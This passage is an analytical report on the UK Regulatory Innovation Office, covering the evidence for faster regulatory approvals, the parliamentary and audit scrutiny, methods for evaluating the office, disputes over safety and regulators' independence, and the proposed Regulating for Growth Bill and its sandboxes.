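Willetts begins his case for reform with economic research, including an estimate that regulation reduced US growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. The estimate comes from *The cumulative cost of regulations* (2020), by the economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto. They used a database that counts restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. They fitted a model of investment and innovation to data on 22 industries and used it to calculate how fast the economy would have grown if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. Willetts gives the period as 1997 to 2012, but the data start in 1977, so 1997 is probably a misprint.

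The 0.8 points are therefore the gap between the real economy and a simulated one, and they depend on the model being right. A more basic problem with applying them to the office is that the study measures the amount of regulation, while the office mostly tries to get regulators to apply existing rules faster. A rule contains the same number of restrictive words however long a regulator takes to apply it, so the count wouldn't change if the FSA hired more scientists and cleared its queue.

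The same problem affects Willetts's Canadian example, which he takes from two think-tank reports. In 2001 a new government in British Columbia set out to cut the number of regulatory requirements by a third in three years. The province's economy had been growing more slowly than Canada's, but its growth rate then rose by 1 percentage point and overtook the national average. However, the government also cut income tax by about a quarter in 2001, and prices for the province's commodities later rose. It is therefore hard to know how much of the extra growth came from deregulation, and harder still to know whether any came from quicker approvals.

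Frontier Economics' 2012 review for the business department is more relevant because it separates kinds of regulation. As Willetts summarises it, environmental regulation could help growth by prompting firms to innovate, while product market regulation did the most harm because it kept new firms out. Slow approvals also keep new firms out, and they hurt start-ups with impatient investors more than they hurt established companies. The review therefore gives some support to the office's choice of target, but it includes no estimate of how much growth would come from shortening the wait by a month.

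Willetts also cites a survey of small British health technology companies, 24% of which aimed to launch in the US instead of the UK. Their reasons were the size of the American market and its more favourable regulation, and a faster MHRA could address only the regulation.

Ministers have said that regulation costs £70 billion a year, a figure that goes back to a 2005 report. It does not measure regulation's effect on growth, because the same rules may also prevent losses or give customers the confidence to buy. The figure is also more than three times the £22.4 billion that officials now give for the administrative part of the cost. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, noted in 2026 that nobody knows the full cost to business of complying with regulation.

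Even if the office succeeds, its effect on growth may differ from the one in these studies. If every new product reached the market two years earlier, the economy would gain two years of benefits once. It would grow faster every year after that only if the shorter wait also persuaded firms to develop more products. That is plausible, and its effect could be larger than the one-off gain, but none of the figures that Willetts and ministers cite measures it.

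### The audits of the wider programme

The Public Accounts Committee reported on the Regulation Action Plan, the programme to which the office belongs, in *Regulating for growth* (June 2026). It concluded that the Treasury and the business department had no robust plan for cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25%. The committee wanted milestones, independent checks on the savings, and a table of what each department would do. It also wanted the government to publish the extra costs expected from new laws and to give each department its own target if the programme was off track at the halfway point.

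Ministers accepted most of this in the *Treasury Minutes*, the UK government's formal reply to the committee. They put the savings so far at a little over a third of the target, and said about three quarters of those savings came from measures already in force. They rejected the last recommendation, arguing that the target is collective and that they already monitor the cost of new laws.

Officials have accepted independent checks less firmly than the reply suggests. It marks the recommendation as implemented, but the text below says officials are still "exploring a range of options", including independent validation. In October the Public Accounts Committee wrote again to the business department about the inquiry.

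According to the National Audit Office, officials reported that a similar programme had cut administrative costs by 27% between 2005 and 2010, but nobody outside government validated the savings. Officials also based the current baseline partly on a survey question that probably captures wider costs of regulation, not just the administrative costs they have promised to cut.

Most of this has little to do with new technology. The target counts some costs of unexpected delay and unclear guidance, so the office could help meet it. But the four future savings that the government highlighted in its reply concern corporate reporting, information on the government's website, financial thresholds for charities and a register of underground pipes and cables. The government could meet the whole target without approving drones or novel foods any faster.

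The committee also concluded that the Treasury does not know what risks it expects regulators to take. This conclusion matters more for the office, because its whole approach depends on persuading regulators to accept a little more risk for a larger benefit. That is difficult if ministers haven't said how much risk is acceptable. The government agreed to address this through sector-specific steers and a stronger growth duty.

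The National Audit Office mentions the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) only briefly. It notes that departments rated three of the plan's four innovation initiatives, which RIO supports, as on track. The auditors examined the Treasury and the business department, and did not test whether RIO had made any approval faster.

### A fair test of the office

None of these evaluations and audits measures the effect of the office itself. Doing so would require knowing how long approvals took before it became involved, which is hard to establish. The FSA has promised to halve the wait for cell-grown foods from five years, but the National Audit Office describes the five-year figure as an estimate because no such product had completed the process in Britain. The target of two and a half years would match the time a routine novel food takes now.

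For each field, the office could publish the dates of every application and decision, and the number of days spent waiting for the applicant to reply. Evaluators could then follow everyone who applied in a given period, including those who were still waiting or had given up. That would avoid the bias that may affect the 60% figure for drones.

Evaluations of the office would also need a comparison group, because approval times change for other reasons. Until 2025, for example, each novel food needed its own legislation before it could go on sale. The National Audit Office reports that a minister's decision is now enough in Great Britain, and the product is then listed in an online register. This seems to conflict with the demanding parliamentary process that Willetts described to the Lords in February 2026. If the auditors are right, all novel foods should be approved faster, and a simple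 before-and-after comparison would attribute the effect of this separate reform to the office.

Evaluators could estimate the office's effect by comparing waiting times for cell-grown foods with those for other novel foods. If the wait fell by 18 months for cell-grown products and by six months for the rest, the extra 12 months might be due to the office's support. But this comparison would overstate the office's effect if the Food Standards Agency had moved staff from other applications to cell-grown products, because the other applicants would then have waited longer than they otherwise would have. Evaluators would therefore also have to check that the total queue had shrunk.

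A lottery would show more clearly whether the office's help shortens waits. The office could choose at random among cases of similar importance, help some straight away and the others later, then compare how long each group waited. Ministers might dislike leaving a promising firm to chance, but the office has too few staff to take up every case that businesses bring to it, so some firms have to wait anyway.

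Safety is the hardest part to measure, because serious accidents are rare. To be reasonably confident that drones have fewer than one serious accident in 10,000 flights, evaluators would need about 30,000 flights without one. At the three flights a day that operators reported to the CAA's test team up to March 2026, that would take 27 years. Drone deliveries should make this much faster, but for now evaluators would have to rely on more common warning signs, such as drones leaving their planned routes. For foods and medical software, they could count recalls, reported harms and approvals that the regulator later withdrew. They could then compare the rates for products that did and did not go through the faster process.

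## The dispute over safety, independence and deregulation

Nobody can yet tell from accident records whether faster approval makes people less safe, so the dispute over the office's approach is mostly about principle. Its chair, David Willetts, argues that regulators count only the risks in their own area and judge a new technology against perfection instead of what it would replace. He says how much risk the public should bear is a political question, so elected ministers may answer it. He concludes that ministers should steer regulators to weigh benefits and risks outside their usual field. In February 2026, members of a House of Lords committee questioned him on most of this argument, and some of his replies were much stronger than others.

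### Drones and falls from height

Willetts writes that 50 workers died in falls from height in 2023-24, a third of all deaths at work. Some such falls happen while people inspect tall structures, a job a drone could do instead. The CAA counts only the risks in the air, so keeping those very low might increase the overall risk.

The reasoning is sound, but drones could prevent only some of the 50 deaths. A drone can photograph a damaged roof but can't repair it, and Willetts doesn't estimate how many of the dead were only inspecting something, or the risk to people beneath the drones. The example shows that the CAA's calculation is incomplete, but not what the full result would be. Willetts told the Industry and Regulators Committee that, as far as he knew, no civilian drone had ever killed anyone in Europe. That is encouraging, but those drones were flying under the strict rules he wants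 to relax.

Baroness Hayter, who chaired the committee, asked whether a greater appetite for risk would endanger consumers, passengers, patients, workers or the environment. She had served on a consumer panel for financial services during the 2008 crash, when many people were left with houses worth less than they had paid. Willetts had earlier praised the head of the FCA for wanting looser mortgage rules, which would help more young people buy homes but lead to a few more defaults. He conceded that this was a trade-off, but said that the office does not handle financial regulation and that new technologies often reduce risk as well as bringing benefits.

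Willetts's reply works for a drone inspection that spares a worker a dangerous climb, but less well when one person gains and another bears the risk, as when a drone carrying someone else's parcel flies over a pedestrian. Willetts himself observes that people expect far lower risk as airline passengers than as drivers, because passengers have no control. A pedestrian could reasonably object to a smaller risk than a trained climber accepts, and a simple count of deaths would not reflect that difference.

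### Compared with what?

Willetts expects a self-driving car to have an accident one day, and he wants people to judge that accident against the roughly 1,300 deaths a year that he attributes to cars today. He thinks regulators apply stricter tests to new technologies than they applied to old ones. He partly blames the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". As technology improves, lower risk becomes practicable, so regulators can keep tightening the standard. Society then gets the gains from progress as extra safety, even where people might have preferred a lower price.

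Delay can also cause harm. Willetts cites a 2001 EU directive on clinical trials, which required strict approvals to protect patients. The burden discouraged flexible trials, in which researchers can stop an unsafe treatment early, so some patients stayed longer on drugs that were harming them or doing nothing. Lord Fuller, a committee member, described a company with a new way of destroying kidney tumours that ran out of money because its European safety mark took eight years. Patients lost out if the treatment worked, but we can't tell from the company's failure whether it did.

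Comparing a new technology with an old one is fair only if the new one replaces the old. A drone carrying a blood sample may replace a motorcycle trip, but a drone that makes coffee delivery cheap may add a trip that nobody would otherwise have made. The new risk is also more uncertain, because regulators have decades of records on cars and very few on pavement robots. Willetts's reasonable answer is to introduce technologies gradually, watch the results, and tighten or loosen the rules as evidence arrives. That requires regulators to keep collecting data after approval, but the office's reported results have mostly concerned the period before approval.

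### When a steer becomes an order

Someone has to weigh one group's safety against another's, such as a climber's against a pedestrian's. Willetts rejects the idea of a super-regulator with power to overrule the others, because it would add another stage and make existing regulators look like subordinates. He proposes a group of ministers from the departments that stand to benefit, with the Treasury included. They would send regulators a joint letter setting out the wider view, which would also protect officials if something went wrong. Ministers could also publish how much risk each regulator should accept.

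When Hayter asked whether such steers would undermine regulators' independence, Willetts cited the legal limits on steers and also argued that ministers may legitimately tell regulators which wider benefits to consider. As an example of what happens when they don't, he cited a review of the water industry that found many regulators with narrow duties and nobody responsible for the whole system.

This is a good defence of general steers, but a banking case reported in City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda* suggests that it doesn't extend to intervening in individual cases. In 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, tried to arrange a meeting between banking regulators and Revolut, a financial technology firm seeking a full UK licence. The governor of the Bank of England reportedly blocked it over concerns about political interference. A minister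 who tells a regulator that competition in banking matters is giving a general steer, but joining a discussion about one firm's licence comes close to taking part in the decision.

The line is harder to draw with new technologies, because perhaps only one or two companies can supply what ministers want. Willetts has good reasons for wanting more specific letters, but the more specific they are, the closer ministers come to choosing a winner. He goes further in his pamphlet than in his testimony, complaining that there is "no real mechanism for overriding" regulators in the wider interest. Overriding a regulator is a much stronger step than pointing out a benefit it has missed.

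Baroness Harding, another member, had the opposite worry, that ministers often find it convenient to leave hard choices to regulators. Willetts called this "a very fair challenge" and answered that steers should promise wider benefits, often including lower risk. He noted that drones have made most progress where they provide a public service. This is shrewd advice on which letters a minister will sign, but it doesn't help a regulator whose decision would make some people less safe so that others can gain. Such a regulator needs ministers' support most. Ministers told the committee that secretaries of state should "stand behind" regulators that take risks. The prime minister and the chancellor have changed since then, so a regulator can't be sure that such support will outlast the minister who offers it.

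### Missing the next danger

Baroness Drake pointed out that some of the worst regulatory failures, such as the financial crisis, happened because regulators were absorbed in detailed rules and missed a new risk. She asked how the office would make regulators better at spotting such risks, as well as more efficient.

Willetts replied that the office can help regulators through foresight exercises, which try to predict where technology is going, and by inviting start-ups to describe their plans. He gave the example of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, whose legal framework dates from about 1990. Scientists may now be able to make something like an embryo from a stem cell, and the authority needs to know this early so that Parliament can decide whether the law should treat it as an embryo.

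The example is a good one, but it describes the work of a respected regulator and the ethicists around it more than that of the office. Start-ups know their technology well, but have little reason to dwell on its dangers. When Drake asked Willetts whether he looked for emerging risks in a structured way, Willetts said that capacity was limited and that the Regulatory Horizons Council does more of the long-term thinking. This was his weakest answer, because a regulator under pressure to speed up approvals may have less time to look for risks, and he named no programme of the office's own that would make up for that.

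### The committee's verdict and the growth duty

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee heard 29 witnesses and received 124 written submissions before publishing *Time is money* in May 2026. The committee agrees with Willetts that the government should decide which risks people bear and that Parliament should scrutinise the decision. It also accepts that regulators have reasons to be cautious. Robert Colvile, who runs the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, told the committee that nobody is promoted for approving a company that later succeeds, while a failure leads to a hostile parliamentary hearing. Dan Corry, who reviewed environmental regulation for the government, said senior officials had told him they were trying hard not to be risk-averse, while junior ones thought taking a risk would harm their careers if it led to even the threat of a court case.

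However, the committee criticised the government for telling regulators to be less risk-averse without explaining whether the public should bear more risk or whether regulators should simply be more open to new ideas. It asked for guidance that ranks each regulator's conflicting objectives and states how much risk the regulator should accept. It also doubted that everyone meant the same thing by "risk". Willetts's pamphlet supports this doubt. He defines a hazard as "risk times dose", whereas safety specialists usually define a hazard as something that could cause harm and say the risk depends on how much people are exposed to it.

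The growth duty, in force since 2017, was supposed to change the priorities of the 61 regulators it covers. The FCA has had a stronger version, a secondary objective, since 2023, and an official told the committee that the government was considering something similar for other regulators. Colvile and some others wanted a stronger duty, even one that made growth a primary aim. Lawrence Tallon, who heads the MHRA, did not expect a stronger duty to "massively change" its work. A technology industry association feared that regulators would describe whatever they had already decided as good for growth, adding paperwork but changing nothing else.

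A stronger duty would probably make the most difference in court. Willetts told the Lords that it gives regulators "greater legal back-up", so an official who approves a new product could better defend the decision if a rival challenged it. But it would not settle what happens when growth conflicts with safety. The FSA's chief executive told the committee that protecting public health is the agency's overriding statutory objective, and ministers have said that regulators will keep their core functions.

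The UK government's formal reply, *Government Response to the Committee's report on Time is Money* (2026), is dated 8 July. In its progress report that month, the government promised steers tailored to each sector and described the "growth goals" it had agreed with regulators, such as quicker electricity connections for data centres and clearer guidance on robots. These goals help a regulator decide what to do first, but they don't provide the statement the committee asked for on how much risk to accept.

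### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The day after the committee's report came out, ministers announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, the government's annual statement of planned laws. The bill would strengthen the growth duty, give ministers a legal power to issue steers, and require regulators to report on what they had done to support growth. City AM names the HSE, Natural England and the Environment Agency among the regulators the government wants the bill to cover.

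The Bill would also allow rule-suspending sandboxes across the economy. Guidance in the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) sets out how these would work:

1. The government identifies a law that is blocking an innovation and legislates to create a sandbox for it.
2. Businesses apply to join, and agree the limits of the trial and its safeguards before they start.
3. They test the product, in some cases on the live market, under continuous monitoring.
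4. The government evaluates the evidence and decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law.
5. It publishes the findings, and successful products can expand across the country.

The safeguards include time limits, oversight by regulators and the ability to pause or stop a trial if risks emerge. The government's briefing on the Bill also promised protections for consumers, workers and human rights, according to *King's Speech*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. These promises are sensible, but the guidance doesn't say who would compensate an injured bystander or whether anyone independent would judge the results. The same government would choose the law to suspend, run the trial and decide whether it had worked. A short trial could also miss rare accidents, which matters more when its result can change the law for everyone.

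Willetts cites the FCA's power to suspend legislation as the model for these powers. He told the Lords that it dates from about 2014, but he seems to have confused two schemes. The FCA opened its general sandbox in 2016. The power belongs to the separate Digital Securities Sandbox, which relies on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 and covers only the trading and settlement of securities such as shares and bonds. Hayter suggested to him that it might matter whether a trial risks money or safety. Willetts replied, correctly, that some safety gains can be found only by trying a different way of working. But a regulator can cap the money at stake in a financial trial and order compensation afterwards, and neither measure does much for someone who has been badly hurt, so experience with securities is little help in deciding how to protect patients or pedestrians.

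The powers would also shift some control from Parliament to ministers. The guidance refers to the government "laying" legislation to make successful changes permanent, which usually means secondary legislation. Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it. A power to alter an Act of Parliament in this way is known as a Henry VIII clause. Willetts admitted to the Lords that members of both Houses distrust such clauses, and that he had probably made speeches against them himself. But he also thinks Parliament's procedures for approving some technologies are far more demanding than those for others.

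The case for the powers is strongest where an old law blocks something its drafters could not have imagined, as the Highway Act 1835 may do with delivery robots. A trial would give Parliament evidence before it changed the law permanently. This supports suspending a law for a limited time more strongly than it supports letting ministers make the change permanent without a full debate, because Parliament could use the same evidence to pass an ordinary Act. The government replies that firms would have to wait too long. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects the powers for ministers to direct regulators to be particularly controversial in the Lords. He recalls that the government's AI action plan raised the idea of moving a regulator's functions to another body if it proved too cautious. A regulator that remembered this might take a steer from ministers as a warning that it could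 lose functions.

Ministers have named four early uses: medicines and medical devices, crewless ships, pavement robots, and the AI Growth Lab. The Growth Lab would bring several regulators together to test AI products that current rules hold back, in fields from banking to education. It would go beyond the MHRA's AI Airlock, which is only advisory. The July progress report gives the office a role in only one of the four new sandboxes, for pavement robots. Local leaders would control robot services in their area, while national government would check that the robots were safe by design. The government says protecting disabled people is a priority. Pavement users, unlike customers, will not have chosen to take part.

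It is unclear whether the government had introduced the Bill by early December 2026. The UK Government still described it as "upcoming" in July. In September the new chancellor, John Healey, backed powers to test and expand technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). Even if ministers introduced the Bill soon afterwards, Parliament is unlikely to have passed it yet, so the office is probably still working without these powers.

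### Critics of the growth agenda

Most consumer, union and environmental groups have criticised the government's wider push for growth but have seldom criticised the office itself. Unchecked UK, a think tank that campaigns for public protection, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the growth duty can conflict directly with protecting health and the environment. The committee also lists the Trades Union Congress and WWF-UK among the witnesses who thought a greater focus on growth could force regulators to trade off their other objectives.

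The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, argued that regulators shouldn't decide which risks the public must accept for the sake of growth. It asked the government to specify "which types of harm they should be less cautious about". Willetts also wants ministers to decide, but he would present the choice as a way to reduce overall risk. The authority's request would require ministers to admit that some people might be worse off.

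Consumer groups don't all want more rules. Anne Pardoe of Citizens Advice told the committee that the wrong regulation can hamper businesses. She cited a broad duty on financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, which had allowed the government to remove detailed rules. In October the consumer campaigner James Daley called on Healey to give the FCA back the power to use that duty fully, in *Why the new chancellor must rebalance growth and consumer protection* (2026). His complaint is about financial regulation, which is outside the office's remit.

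Not all technology firms want lower standards. The chief operating officer of MyCardium AI, a start-up that uses AI to improve heart scans, told the committee he was happy to have gone through robust checks. Businesses mainly asked for faster decisions, and the committee agreed that regulators should speed up for everyone. But it was wary of letting companies pay for faster service, which could damage public trust and put smaller firms at a disadvantage.

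Before the office opened, some peers wanted a stronger check on regulators. In a September 2024 debate, Lord Hollick cited the Grenfell Tower fire as he warned against careless deregulation. The Industry and Regulators Committee proposed an independent office for regulatory performance that would give each regulator an annual report card, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024). It asked ministers to consider the idea when they created the Regulatory Innovation Office. Ministers have since started reviewing the main regulators' performance twice a year and publishing the results on a dashboard. These reviews are useful, but the ministers checking the regulators are also the ones telling them to go faster.

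### Too weak to matter?

Critics of the office itself usually say it does too little. Lord Teverson admitted to Willetts that he had barely heard of the office before joining the committee. Lord Fuller asked how 25 people could help the hundreds of companies that don't know how to navigate the system. Willetts accepted that there was much more to do, but said he was not asking for more money. The office's lack of power is also its best defence against the charge that it endangers the public, because the CAA or the MHRA can always refuse its requests.

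John Kingman and Shriti Vadera think the real problem is the government's own incentives. Ministers are under constant pressure to regulate, while businesses, consumers and public services pay most of the cost, so new rules pile up. Kingman and Vadera cite survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on regulation as medium-sized ones. They want the government to measure the cost of meeting the rules as well as the cost of the paperwork, and to publish a baseline within a year. They also want it to keep the total cost no higher than in July 2024 for the rest of this Parliament, which would mean cutting old rules to make room for new ones.

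This would be a much stronger measure than anything the office can offer. Healey has already accepted part of it by restoring the Better Regulation Executive, but Business Quarter describes the executive's task as meeting the existing 25% target for administrative costs, which is narrower than the cap Kingman and Vadera want.

A cap would force ministers to choose between rules, which the office cannot make them do. But a cap on costs alone could make the opposite mistake to the one Willetts sees in regulators. A rule that costs firms £10 million and prevents £50 million of injuries would use up as much of the allowance as a useless rule with the same cost. The cap might not help a drone company either, since the cost of an invention that never reaches the market is hard to include in a baseline. A meeting with the office and the CAA might help that company more than a lower national total.
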